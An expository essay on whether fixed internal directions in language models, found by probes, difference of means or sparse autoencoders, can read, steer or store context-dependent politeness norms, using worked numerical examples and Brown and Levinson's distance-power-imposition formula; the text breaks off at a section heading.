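# Can fixed internal directions in language models capture context-dependent social norms?

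## Social norms of speech and directions inside a language model

Social norms of speech are the informal rules by which people judge a remark fitting, cold or rude. The same words can be fitting or rude depending on who hears them. "Shut the window, would you?" is an ordinary thing to say to a sister in the kitchen, but a stranger on a train may find it brusque, and a manager in a meeting may hear an order from someone with no standing to give one. The softer "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but might you possibly close the window?" suits the manager and is acceptable to the stranger, but it will make the sister wonder what she has done wrong.

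Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write requests like these for people in all of those positions. Researchers who study the internals of these models often describe a concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as a direction in the space of numbers that the model computes. Norms of speech are hard to describe this way because whether a remark is acceptable depends on who hears it.

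### What makes a request appropriate

Pragmatics is the study of language in use, whereas semantics studies what a sentence means regardless of who says it. Pragmatics deals with utterances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) defines as the intentional acts of speakers at particular times and places. The relevant facts include who is speaking, what the speaker intends, what beliefs the speaker and hearer share, and which social institutions are involved. Much of the classic work concerns what people convey beyond what they literally say. For example, "It's cold in here" contains no request, but when a guest says it beside an open window, someone usually closes the window. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers work out such hints by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and inferring what the remark must then mean.

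Politeness also raises the question of whether an utterance was appropriate, which is separate from its form. The form of a request consists of features of its wording, such as formality or deference. Its appropriateness is how well it fits the norms of its context, which includes the speaker, the addressee, their relationship, the situation, the culture and the earlier conversation. The apologetic request about the window has the same form in the kitchen and in the meeting, but its appropriateness differs.

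Social norms mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various people in different situations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). They cover theft and broken promises, and also how close to stand to someone in conversation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explains how norms arise from conventions and sanctions. Conventions are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. For example, English speakers say "hello" when they pick up the phone, though another word would do as well if everyone else used it. Sanctions are words or acts, such as a frown, that convey approval or disapproval. When a way of sanctioning becomes a convention across a whole society,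 so that even strangers approve and disapprove of the same things, the behaviour it encourages is a norm.

Norms in this sense govern conduct among strangers. Conduct among family and friends also depends on their shared history. Two friends may treat insults as jokes, although the wider norm would condemn the same words, and whose turn it is to buy the next round in a pub depends on who bought the last one. One person can change such an understanding alone, for instance by betraying a friend, whereas a norm changes only when many people change together. Some theorists prefer a broader use of the word "norm". In a later version of the theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a rival tradition that studies expectations between two familiar partners, and they apply their own account mainly to strangers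 "who may never meet a second time".

The window request fits the division fairly well. Norms almost entirely determine how someone asks the stranger on the train, while years of living together determine much of how they ask their sister. The manager falls somewhere between. Norms attached to the two roles apply, but Leibo and colleagues point out that an employee and a manager can also reach their own understanding, such as that leaving early on Fridays to fetch a child is fine. Culture also affects all three cases. How such factors combine is disputed, and the best-known proposal, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, adds them up.

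Anyone looking for a norm inside a language model faces two problems. The first is that the model may not have learned the norm. Text by millions of people contains plenty of evidence about how strangers treat one another, but a private understanding between two sisters reaches the model only if somebody types it in. The second is that the norm may be hard to measure. Leibo and colleagues hold that many norms are implicit, meaning that members of a community agree on particular cases but cannot state the rule. An experimenter therefore cannot look up how indirect a request to a stranger has to be, and needs judgements of examples from a particular group of people.

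### Activations, directions and projections

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the steps in between. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, the same list wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then transforms these lists in turn, and each layer mixes in information from other tokens in the text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In current models it often has more than a thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

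Because of the mixing, an activation depends on context as well as on the word. In most of today's models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" cannot differ, since the words that distinguish the two senses come later. Likewise, the activations at a request can reflect who is listening only if the prompt describes the manager before the request. If the description comes afterwards, a researcher who measures activations at the request will find no information about the hearer.

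A direction is a vector, or arrow, in this space. It is fixed if the same vector is used in every context. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. If the vector has length 1, the projection is the sum of the products of the activation's entries and the vector's matching entries.

In an invented two-dimensional example, two formal sentences have the activations (2, 5) and (6, 5), and two informal ones have (−1, 1) and (3, 1). The formal average is (4, 5) and the informal average is (1, 1). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of (2, 5) onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The other formal sentence has a projection of 7.6, and the informal ones have projections of 0.2 and 2.6, so a cut-off at 4 separates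 the formal sentences from the informal ones.

This method is called the difference of means. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes it alongside several others. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label, here formal or informal, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, and the resulting weights form a direction. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. *AxBench* computes it from the activations of the positive examples alone, after subtracting their average.

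These methods can give different results, even on four points. The probe in the table below uses the type that maximizes the gap between the two classes.

| Method | Direction | Formal sentences | Informal sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.2 and 7.6 | 0.2 and 2.6 |
| Linear probe | (0, 1) | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| First principal component of the formal sentences | (1, 0) | 2 and 6 | −1 and 3 |

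The principal component fails here because it captures a difference between the two formal sentences instead of formality. Those sentences differ from each other only in the first coordinate, perhaps because one is longer. What counts as a model's formality direction therefore always depends on the method and the examples used to find it.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions, chosen from a stock much larger than the number of entries in the activation. Each learned direction is called a feature, and people or other models try to name it from the texts on which it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the result as a set of linear probes without known labels. They also caution that the list of features may be incomplete, so the absence of a feature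 for some norm would be only weak evidence that the model does not represent that norm.

### Adding a direction to change behaviour

So far the directions have only served to measure something. Researchers also use them to intervene. They add a multiple of a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Vogels, Wong and colleagues note in *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) that the experimenter also has to choose the layers and token positions at which to add the vector. In the two-dimensional example, an informal request with the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on v. With α = 4, the new activation is (2 + 2.4, 1 + 3.2) = (4.4, 4.2), and its projection is 6, close to the formal average of 6.4. All later layers then compute with the new activation, and if the method works, the model's next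 words are more formal.

A direction that separates formal from informal sentences well can still have little influence on what the model writes, which is why Wu and colleagues scored detection and steering separately. They tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but no method steered the model as well as a plain written instruction in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen have since made the autoencoders considerably better at steering by using labelled data to select the features, but they still fall short of prompting.

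### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all these methods predates today's chatbots. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented the change of gender. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic stated the general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers still rely widely on the weak version, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) calls the hypothesis "one of the most enduring ideas in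 interpretability". The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and there is no consensus on how to state the hypothesis, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

Whether linear probes find a direction for a feature can depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Norms of speech are also relative to the people involved, so a failed search for a "polite" direction might result from a poor choice of label.

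Two further parts of the hypothesis matter most for norms. The first is universality, which Braun lists among the properties of an ideal direction, meaning that the same vector applies across contexts and even across languages. Where universality fails, steering needs controls that depend on the context. The second, which *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) makes explicit, is that the projection should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property. Formality could plausibly meet both requirements, but appropriateness does not rise steadily with formality. Suppose that in the example a projection near 6 suits the manager and one near 2 suits the sister. Adding 4v to the casual request then makes it suitable for the manager but too formal for the sister.

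A fixed direction could still represent appropriateness. By the time the model processes the request, its layers have combined the words with information about the hearer from the earlier text. The same words might therefore have a high projection on a fixed vector after a description of the sister and a low one after a description of the manager, because earlier layers have related the words to the person. Only experiments can show whether language models contain such a vector. Can a single vector capture a norm that varies between sister, stranger and manager? "Capture" here could mean that one can read the norm off the vector, control behaviour along it, or find the norm stored there.

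## What it would mean for a direction to capture a norm

Suppose a researcher finds a vector inside a language model and names it the politeness direction. Evidence that the vector captures a norm in one of the three senses (reading, control or storage) often doesn't show whether it does so in the other two.

### Reading, control and storage

The reading claim is about measurement. It holds if, using the same vector and the same cut-off in every context, a remark's activation projects above the cut-off when the remark is appropriate in that context and below it when it is not. The control claim is about intervention. It holds if adding the same vector at the same strength makes the model's replies more appropriate in every context. The storage claim is that the direction itself contains the norm, so anyone who had the vector would have the norm.

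Lee and colleagues make some of the same distinctions in their survey of the linear representation hypothesis. They separate the formation of a representation, meaning that a feature becomes readable from the activations, from its use, meaning that the model's later computation relies on it. A successful probe is evidence only of formation. They also argue that any such claim must specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test data. Otherwise no result could refute it, since a defender can always reply that the feature tested was not one that has a direction. For norms, the test data include a choice of contexts, so a claim about "every context" can in practice cover only the contexts that were tested.

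The direction also has to track whether a request is appropriate, not just how deferential its wording is. A vector that tracks only wording gives the apologetic request about the window the same high projection whether it is made to a manager in a meeting or a sister in the kitchen. If the test data contain only requests to managers, the deferential requests are always the appropriate ones, so accuracy can't show which of the two the vector tracks. The test data also need requests to someone like the sister, where deference is inappropriate.

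### The argument from variation

A fixed direction seems unable to encode a norm, because norms vary with context and the direction does not.

The projection of a model's activations onto a fixed vector can change with context, just as a ruler of fixed length can measure children of different heights. The conclusion therefore does not follow, even though both premises are true. The argument is sound only for the model's first step, before any layer has mixed in information about the hearer.

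At the other end of the model, the argument would prove too much. A language model's last step scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation h with a fixed vector that belongs to that token. Suppose someone describes the hearer, quotes the request and asks the model whether the request is appropriate. If u(yes) and u(no) are the vectors for the two answers, then

log [p(yes) / p(no)] = h · (u(yes) − u(no))

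A model that answers correctly about the sister, the stranger and the manager therefore has a fixed vector, u(yes) − u(no), onto which appropriate requests project positively and inappropriate ones negatively. If fixed directions could not track norms, no such model could answer the question. It remains open whether a similar vector exists earlier, at the layers and tokens where the model is preparing a reply and has not been asked to judge the request.

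Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied how layers handle a task with this structure but no social content. On each trial a model saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", answered "left" or "right", and learned how much money the answer had earned. The rule occasionally reversed without warning, switching the correct answer for every word. A model that learned each word separately would have to get each one wrong again after a reversal. In some sessions the Llama and Qwen models instead made one error and then answered about 80 per cent of the next trials correctly, on words they had not yet seen under the new rule.

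Lower layers mainly encoded which word the model had seen. In the sessions with quick recovery, middle and higher layers also encoded which rule was in force, along directions that stayed similar from word to word. When Zeng and Wang trained the higher layers towards this arrangement, sessions with quick recovery became 2.7 times as common, so the arrangement probably helps the model recover. The vectors for "left" and "right" in the model's last step never changed, although the correct answer to "baf" did. The task was much simpler than following social norms, with two contexts and clear feedback after every answer.

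### Matching a form to an addressee

An activation can contain both the form of a request and the identity of the addressee without letting us read off whether the two fit. Suppose the addressee is either intimate (a = 0) or distant (a = 1), the request is either blunt (f = 0) or deferential (f = 1), and the request is appropriate only when a = f. Real norms are less strict, but the strict case shows the difficulty most clearly.

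| Addressee | Form | Appropriate | a | f | af | 1 − a − f + 2af |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Blunt | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intimate | Deferential | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant | Blunt | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant | Deferential | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum of the two factors has the form s = w₁a + w₂f + b. The two appropriate pairs score b and w₁ + w₂ + b, and the two inappropriate pairs score w₂ + b and w₁ + b. In each case, the two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. If both appropriate pairs scored above some cut-off t and both inappropriate pairs scored below it, the first total would be more than 2t and the second less than 2t. Since the totals are equal, no choice of weights and cut-off separates the appropriate pairs from the inappropriate ones.

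Adding one more number, the product af, is enough. It is 1 only when a deferential request is made to a distant addressee, and including it makes the score in the last column of the table 1 for the appropriate pairs and 0 for the others. If a model's activation had the coordinates (a, f, af), the fixed vector (−1, −1, 2) would distinguish the appropriate pairs from the others in all four cases. The product is an interaction, because the effect of the form on the score now depends on the addressee. The mismatched pairs follow the pattern logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things holds.

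Extra dimensions do not help by themselves. Suppose a model has thousands of dimensions, represents distance along a vector x and deference along a vector y, and adds them to get h = p + ax + fy, where p is constant. The projection of h onto any vector v is then v·p + a(v·x) + f(v·y), up to the length of v, which is still a weighted sum of a and f plus a constant. The four activations are the corners of a parallelogram, with the appropriate pairs at opposite corners, and no flat cut can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Some earlier layer has to compute the product af. A neural network can do this easily with a unit that outputs a + f − 1 when this is positive and zero otherwise, which equals af exactly.

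Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed the contrast in a simulation. They embedded two random signs, each plus or minus one, in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the signs were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1 per cent of the time, about chance. Quadratic probes, which can also use products of coordinates, were always right. A linear probe can get three of the four sign combinations right, but ordinary training on balanced data gives both signs weights near zero, because neither sign alone predicts whether they match.

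Grammar also has matching rules, such as the rule that a verb and its subject must both be singular or both be plural. Lee and Kondor trained probes on the activations of three small Pythia models at the subject and at the verb, then combined the probes' scores. They measured success by the chance that a random agreeing pair outscores a random disagreeing one. A weighted sum of the scores achieved 0.73 to 0.76, and a product achieved 0.90 to 0.96. However, they paired subjects with verbs from other sentences, so the models never processed the two words together and no layer could have related them. The weighted sum's poor result therefore shows only that either the model or the method that reads its activations has to do the multiplication. It doesn't show whether language models do it when they see both words.

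Lee and Kondor's third example is closer to manners. A reply counted as a mismatch if it complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Refusal, like deference, is appropriate only in some contexts. Even a weighted sum reached 0.906, compared with 0.976 for the product.

A weighted sum can separate appropriate from inappropriate pairs well when one of the four combinations is rare. If nobody in the data is blunt to a distant addressee, the score a − f separates them perfectly, because it is 0 for both appropriate pairs and −1 for the remaining inappropriate one. Employees are rarely blunt with their managers, at least in writing, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could appear to capture the norm without using any interaction between the two factors. A fair test needs all four combinations, and more for norms with further factors, such as privacy norms, which depend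 on who passes what kind of information to whom.

### Do models compute the combination?

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), AI safety researcher Sam Marks reports evidence that language models linearly represent arbitrary XORs, that is, whether exactly one of two features is present. He had run the experiment expecting to show the opposite. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. He then trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, Alice as the speaker and the word "not". The probes detected this combination almost perfectly, although the model has no evident use for it. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat the 75 per cent accuracy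 that a weighted sum of the two features can achieve. Their success therefore depended on what the model had learned in training.

Other readers had less success. One tried the same test with product reviews on a different model and got above 90 per cent accuracy for each factor but at most 75 per cent for their XOR. In the tiny Pythia-70M model, readers found XOR accuracy above 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one stage of training. In Marks's own data, activations varied much less along the XOR direction than along the directions for the two factors. One explanation in the discussion is interference, where a model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, and a probe picks up the systematic difference. The probe could then succeed even if the model has no use for the combination.

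*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason probes might miss such combinations. In its toy network, a linear probe can read both a single factor and an XOR, but the weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so when either would work, the trained probe will tend to use the single factor.

This matters when the training data hold the context constant. If a researcher trains a probe only on remarks to strangers, the label "appropriate" fits deferential form and a match between form and hearer equally well. The toy network suggests that the probe will mostly learn the form and then misclassify remarks to sisters. Similarly, a truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Negation reverses which words make a statement true, much as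 a change of addressee can reverse which words are polite, while swapping Alice for Bob has no such effect.

A norm can therefore be read linearly in principle, and trained models sometimes compute the kind of combination this requires. Experiments on cities can't show whether they do so for the sister and the manager.

### A constant shift and a varying target

Control is harder than reading, because the vector now has to push each reply towards a target that moves. Suppose a model's replies have a politeness of 6 on a ten-point scale in three contexts whose norms call for 7, 2 and 8. A steering vector changes the politeness of every reply by the same amount. The best choice for that amount, which turns out to be −1/3, achieves very little:

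| Context | Target | Reply | Error | Error after a shift of −1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Sister | 2 | 6 | −4 | −11/3 |
| Manager | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7/3 |
| Mean squared error | | | 7 | 6.89 |

The reason is general. Let eᵢ be the error in context i, meaning the target minus the model's politeness there, and let ē be the mean error over all contexts. After a constant shift δ the error is eᵢ − δ, which one can write as (eᵢ − ē) + (ē − δ). When one squares this and averages over the contexts, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

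mean squared error = variance of the errors + (ē − δ)²

The best shift, δ = ē, removes the second term and leaves the variance unchanged. In the example the mean error is −1/3, so the shift removes only 1/9 of a point out of 7.

The control claim also requires an improvement in every context, and here the shift makes the replies to the stranger and the manager slightly worse. A constant shift reduces the error in a context only if it moves the score toward the target by less than twice the distance between them. One shift can therefore help in every context only if the model always errs in the same direction. If another model's replies score 8, 3 and 9 for the same three targets, it already adapts to the listener but is one point too polite each time, so a shift of −1 makes every score match its target. Fixed vectors are good at correcting a general bias of this kind, but they cannot add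 sensitivity to context that the model lacks unless the experimenter varies their strength with the context, as some gated methods do.

### When one vector has different effects

The derivation assumes that the vector changes politeness by the same amount in every context. But the layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so the same change to an activation may not change behaviour by the same amount.

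A network with two units is enough to show that the reply is correct. Let c be 1 for the manager and 0 for the sister, and let g, a number between 0 and 10, measure how much care the model takes over its manners. The first unit outputs g − 10(1 − c) if that is positive and zero otherwise. The second does the same with g − 10c. Let the politeness of the model's response be 6 plus the first output minus the second, which is 6 + g for the manager and 6 − g for the sister. If g starts at 0, adding 2 to it raises politeness towards the manager to 8 and lowers it towards the sister to 4. The same fixed vector improves both responses because later layers convert more care into more politeness for the manager and less for the sister.

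How regular the effect of steering is in practice is a question that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, address with a simple model. They treat a language model as having a degree of belief p in a concept, such as a persona that it might adopt, and they work with the log-odds of that belief, log [p / (1 − p)]. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and if the belief depends on the projection onto one of them through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, then adding that direction with strength α raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to α. Examples in the prompt raise them too, each a little less than the one before:

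log-odds = Aα + B + CNᵏ

N is the number of examples in the prompt, k is less than 1, and B reflects the belief before any examples or steering. Bigelow and colleagues estimate A, B, C and k from the model's behaviour.

In the main tests of the formula, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about whether it would say a certain statement. The personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The tests used up to 128 examples in the prompt and a range of steering strengths. For strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers.

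A constant shift in log-odds changes probability by very different amounts depending on the starting point, because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.02 only to 0.13. Suppose the concept is deference, and the model defers to the manager half the time and to the sister 2 per cent of the time. After the shift, it fails to defer to the manager in 12 per cent of cases instead of 50, and wrongly defers to the sister in 13 per cent instead of 2. If the two contexts are equally common, the average error rate falls from 26 to about 12.5 per cent. This improvement is useful, but the vector does not give control in every context, since errors with the sister increase. In this formula, a vector's effect varies in size with the context but always has the same sign.

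A fixed direction is more likely to work if it represents appropriateness instead of deference, because more appropriateness is desirable in every context. The experiment offers weak evidence that this could work. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would have increased matching answers on one half and reduced them on the other. The steering vectors raised the share of matching answers overall, so later layers must have computed from each statement which answer fit the persona. A vector for "considerate speaker" might similarly make a model more formal with one person and more relaxed with another, if the model already represents what consideration requires for each.

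Bigelow and colleagues also report limits to their account. The relation holds only within a range of steering strengths, beyond which the effect stops rising steadily. Steering usually has an effect at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than single answers. This is a serious limitation for norms, because an average over contexts can hide the cases in which the vector does harm.

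### Directions that read and directions that represent

The best vector for reading often differs from the best vector for control, as the earlier example of invented formal and informal sentences shows. The difference of means was (3, 4), but the probe used (0, 1) to exclude irrelevant variation in the first coordinate, where sentences within each group also differed. Adding (0, 1) to an informal sentence changes only its second coordinate, although formal sentences differ from informal ones in both coordinates on average.

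Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They built a series of directions running from a filter of this kind to the plain difference of means, and tested each one as a probe and as a steering vector. They set the steering strengths so that all the directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best probe lay nearer the filter end and the best steering vector nearer the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but for truthfulness it had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect.

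In theory, the direction that represents a feature and the direction used to read it can be almost unrelated. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. In linear representation, the activation is a sum of representation vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In linear accessibility, the dot product of the activation with a probe vector recovers the strength of a feature. This works if the probe vector has a dot product of about 1 with its own feature's representation vector and about 0 with those of all other features. This condition doesn't require a feature's probe and representation vectors to point the same way.

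The construction uses a separate unit vector cᵢ for each feature i and two further unit vectors, p and q, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Feature i's representation vector is cᵢ + λp, and its probe vector is cᵢ + λq. If the unit vectors are exactly perpendicular and λ = 3, the dot product of feature i's two vectors is 1, so the probe reads the feature correctly. But each vector has length √10, so the cosine of the angle between them is only 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees. Adding the representation vector to an activation raises the reading of feature i by 1 and leaves the other readings unchanged. Adding the probe vector raises the reading of feature i by 10 and every other reading by 9. In such a model, a researcher who steered with a perfect probe for politeness would also change every other feature the model represents.

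The construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if the probes are accurate and all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide. The result therefore shows what linear reading allows, but finding how far apart the directions are in real models takes measurements like those of Sadeghi and Becker. The result also bears on sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect a feature and another to rebuild the activation from it. Researchers have wondered which set contains the feature's true direction, and Garg and colleagues answer that a feature can have both a probe direction and a representation direction.

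Models may also fail to use the information a probe can read. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a toxicity probe's score and the model's choice of next token in Gemma 2 2B back to the internal features that produced them. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only to the token changed it every time and left the score at about 102. Some separation was inevitable because they had sorted the features by what each contributed to. When they removed the features that contributed to both, the score fell and the token changed in 38 per cent of cases. The test also covered only one token, and a model's recognition that a remark is offensive may not affect its reply until later.

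Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as naming a word's first letter, when added to its activations. Some of these vectors steer the model even though linear decoders do not detect the task. A more powerful nonlinear decoder recovered the task in five such cases and failed in five others. For naming an object's colour, that decoder at first seemed to succeed, but it did as well or better on a control that measured only what the decoder could learn by itself. A search for norms carries the same risk, because a sufficiently powerful probe could learn from its labels which forms suit which hearers, even if the model had never related the two.

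None of these experiments supports the storage claim, and the four-case example suggests that it is mistaken. In that example, the vector (−1, −1, 2) measured appropriateness from the coordinates (a, f, af). For a society in which people are deferential to intimates and blunt to strangers, a model's earlier layers could replace a with 1 − a throughout, and the same vector would then measure appropriateness under the opposite norm. The two norms differ in how the earlier layers relate the hearer to the words, and the vector only picks up the result.

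## Politeness as a sum of distance, power and imposition

A fixed vector is most likely to capture a norm if the facts that make up a context combine in a simple way. Brown and Levinson proposed adding them up, which is about as simple as possible. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they wanted to explain why speakers of unrelated languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. They studied Tamil (spoken in south India), Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and the English of England and the United States. They reissued the essay as a book, *Politeness* (1987), with a new introduction on the research it had prompted.

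### Face and the acts that threaten it

Brown and Levinson's theory starts from face, the public self-image that people want others to respect, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. They divide face into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act without interference.

Many ordinary acts go against one of these wishes, and Brown and Levinson call them face-threatening acts. A request threatens the hearer's negative face by pressuring them to do something. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for example by admitting a fault when they apologize or acknowledging a debt when they thank someone.

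The table lists the five options for someone who wants a window shut, from least to most protective of the hearer's face.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Bald statement | "Shut the window." |
| Positive politeness | "You look frozen too, mate. Let's get that window shut." |
| Negative politeness | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly shut the window?" |
| Off-record hint | "It's cold in here." |
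| Silence | The speaker puts on a coat. |

In positive politeness, the speaker treats the hearer as a friend, using compliments, jokes or words such as "mate". In negative politeness, the speaker keeps a respectful distance, using apologies, hedges and questions that make it easier to say no. An off-record hint is even less direct, so the hearer can ignore it and the speaker can deny having meant it.

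The more an act threatens face, the further down the list a speaker should go. But the safer options can fail. A hint may go unnoticed, and a speaker who says nothing won't get the window closed. Too much care can also mislead the listener, because an elaborate apology suggests that the speaker sees a serious threat. That may be why the sister in the kitchen wonders what she has done wrong.

### Reducing the context to one number

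Brown and Levinson measure the threat by a single quantity, the weightiness of the act:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition their culture considers the act. Each is a score on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. Politeness should rise with all three, as Ambady, Koo and colleagues (1996) write in *More Than Words*, a study of politeness in Korea and the United States.

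Power, unlike distance, depends on who is speaking to whom, so W is higher when an employee asks a manager to shut the window than when the manager asks the employee. The scores also depend on the situation. If the employee teaches skiing at weekends and the manager turns up for a lesson, the employee has the power during the lesson. Urgency can override the sum, since the theory allows a bald "Watch out!" to anyone.

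Because W squeezes the context into one number, this is the theory of politeness most favourable to a single direction. Suppose a model's activation contains the three scores along vectors d, p and r:

h = h₀ + Dd + Pp + Rr

If none of these three vectors is a linear combination of the other two, some vector v has a dot product of 1 with each of them. The dot product of h with v is then W plus a constant, so no earlier layer has to multiply anything.

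If the activation also contains F, the amount of politeness in the wording, another fixed vector can measure F − W, the request's excess politeness. The scores below are invented, and F is on the same scale as W.

| Hearer | W = D + P + R | F − W for a casual request (F = 3) | F − W for an apologetic request (F = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Stranger | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | −4 | 1 |
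| Manager | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | −5 | 0 |

Suitable requests score close to zero. Unsuitable ones fall on either side, because some are too blunt and others too polite, so separating the two groups takes two cut-offs, at −2 and 2. Two cut-offs also work for the earlier example with four combinations of addressee and form, where f − a is 0 for both appropriate pairs. The theory therefore comes close to supporting the reading claim.

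It supports the control claim less, because the steering strength would have to equal W − F. For the casual request, that is 0 with the sister and 5 with the manager.

### Two favours with the same score

Suppose someone asks a close friend to look after a dog for two weeks. Distance and power are low and the imposition is high, so W = 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. If the same person asks a stranger on a train platform for the time, W = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. According to the formula, both requests need the same amount of politeness.

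Asking a friend to look after a dog and asking a stranger for the time seem to need different kinds of politeness. The speaker might tell the friend how much the dog loves her and promise to return the favour, which is positive politeness. Saying "I do apologize for the intrusion, but might you conceivably be available?" to her would sound as if the two had quarrelled. With the stranger, "Sorry, do you have the time?" is ordinary negative politeness, and the warmth that suits a friend would be unsettling.

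Other scores cause the same problem. On scales from 1 to 5, D, P and R have 125 combinations but only 13 possible totals. Fifteen of those combinations add up to 7, so anything computed from W alone is the same for all 15.

A defender of the theory can reply that W determines only how much protection the hearer's face needs, and that speakers choose their exact words on other grounds. This is reasonable, but it means that W alone doesn't determine which of the five strategies is appropriate, because positive and negative politeness are separate steps on the list.

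Another reply is that the scores are wrong. Friends owe each other favours, so looking after the dog may be an imposition of 3 for a friend, even if it would be 5 for anyone else. W is then 5 for the friend and 7 for the stranger, so the theory can assign them different strategies. But R now depends on D, so the factors still interact, inside the scoring. Researchers could also keep adjusting R until the formula gives the right answer. A fair test would have some people score the three factors and others write the requests without seeing the scores.

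Even such a test relies on the scores staying constant during a conversation. *Politeness and impoliteness* (Brown, 2017) describes a shift in the field towards treating politeness as something people negotiate as they interact.

The two favours are evidence against using a single number for politeness, but not against fixed directions in general. Distance alone distinguishes them, since D is 1 for the friend and 4 for the stranger. A model could use one fixed direction for how much care a request needs and a second for which kind of care.

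The distinction also matters for finding a politeness direction. If half the polite examples in a data set are warm and half are deferential, the difference of means between polite and rude examples points partly towards each. Adding this direction would make the request to the friend both warmer and more apologetic. The everyday word "polite" doesn't help annotators distinguish the two. Dimitrova-Galaczi argues in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that some disputes in the field come from confusing the everyday notion of politeness with the theoretical one.

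### Whether the three factors add

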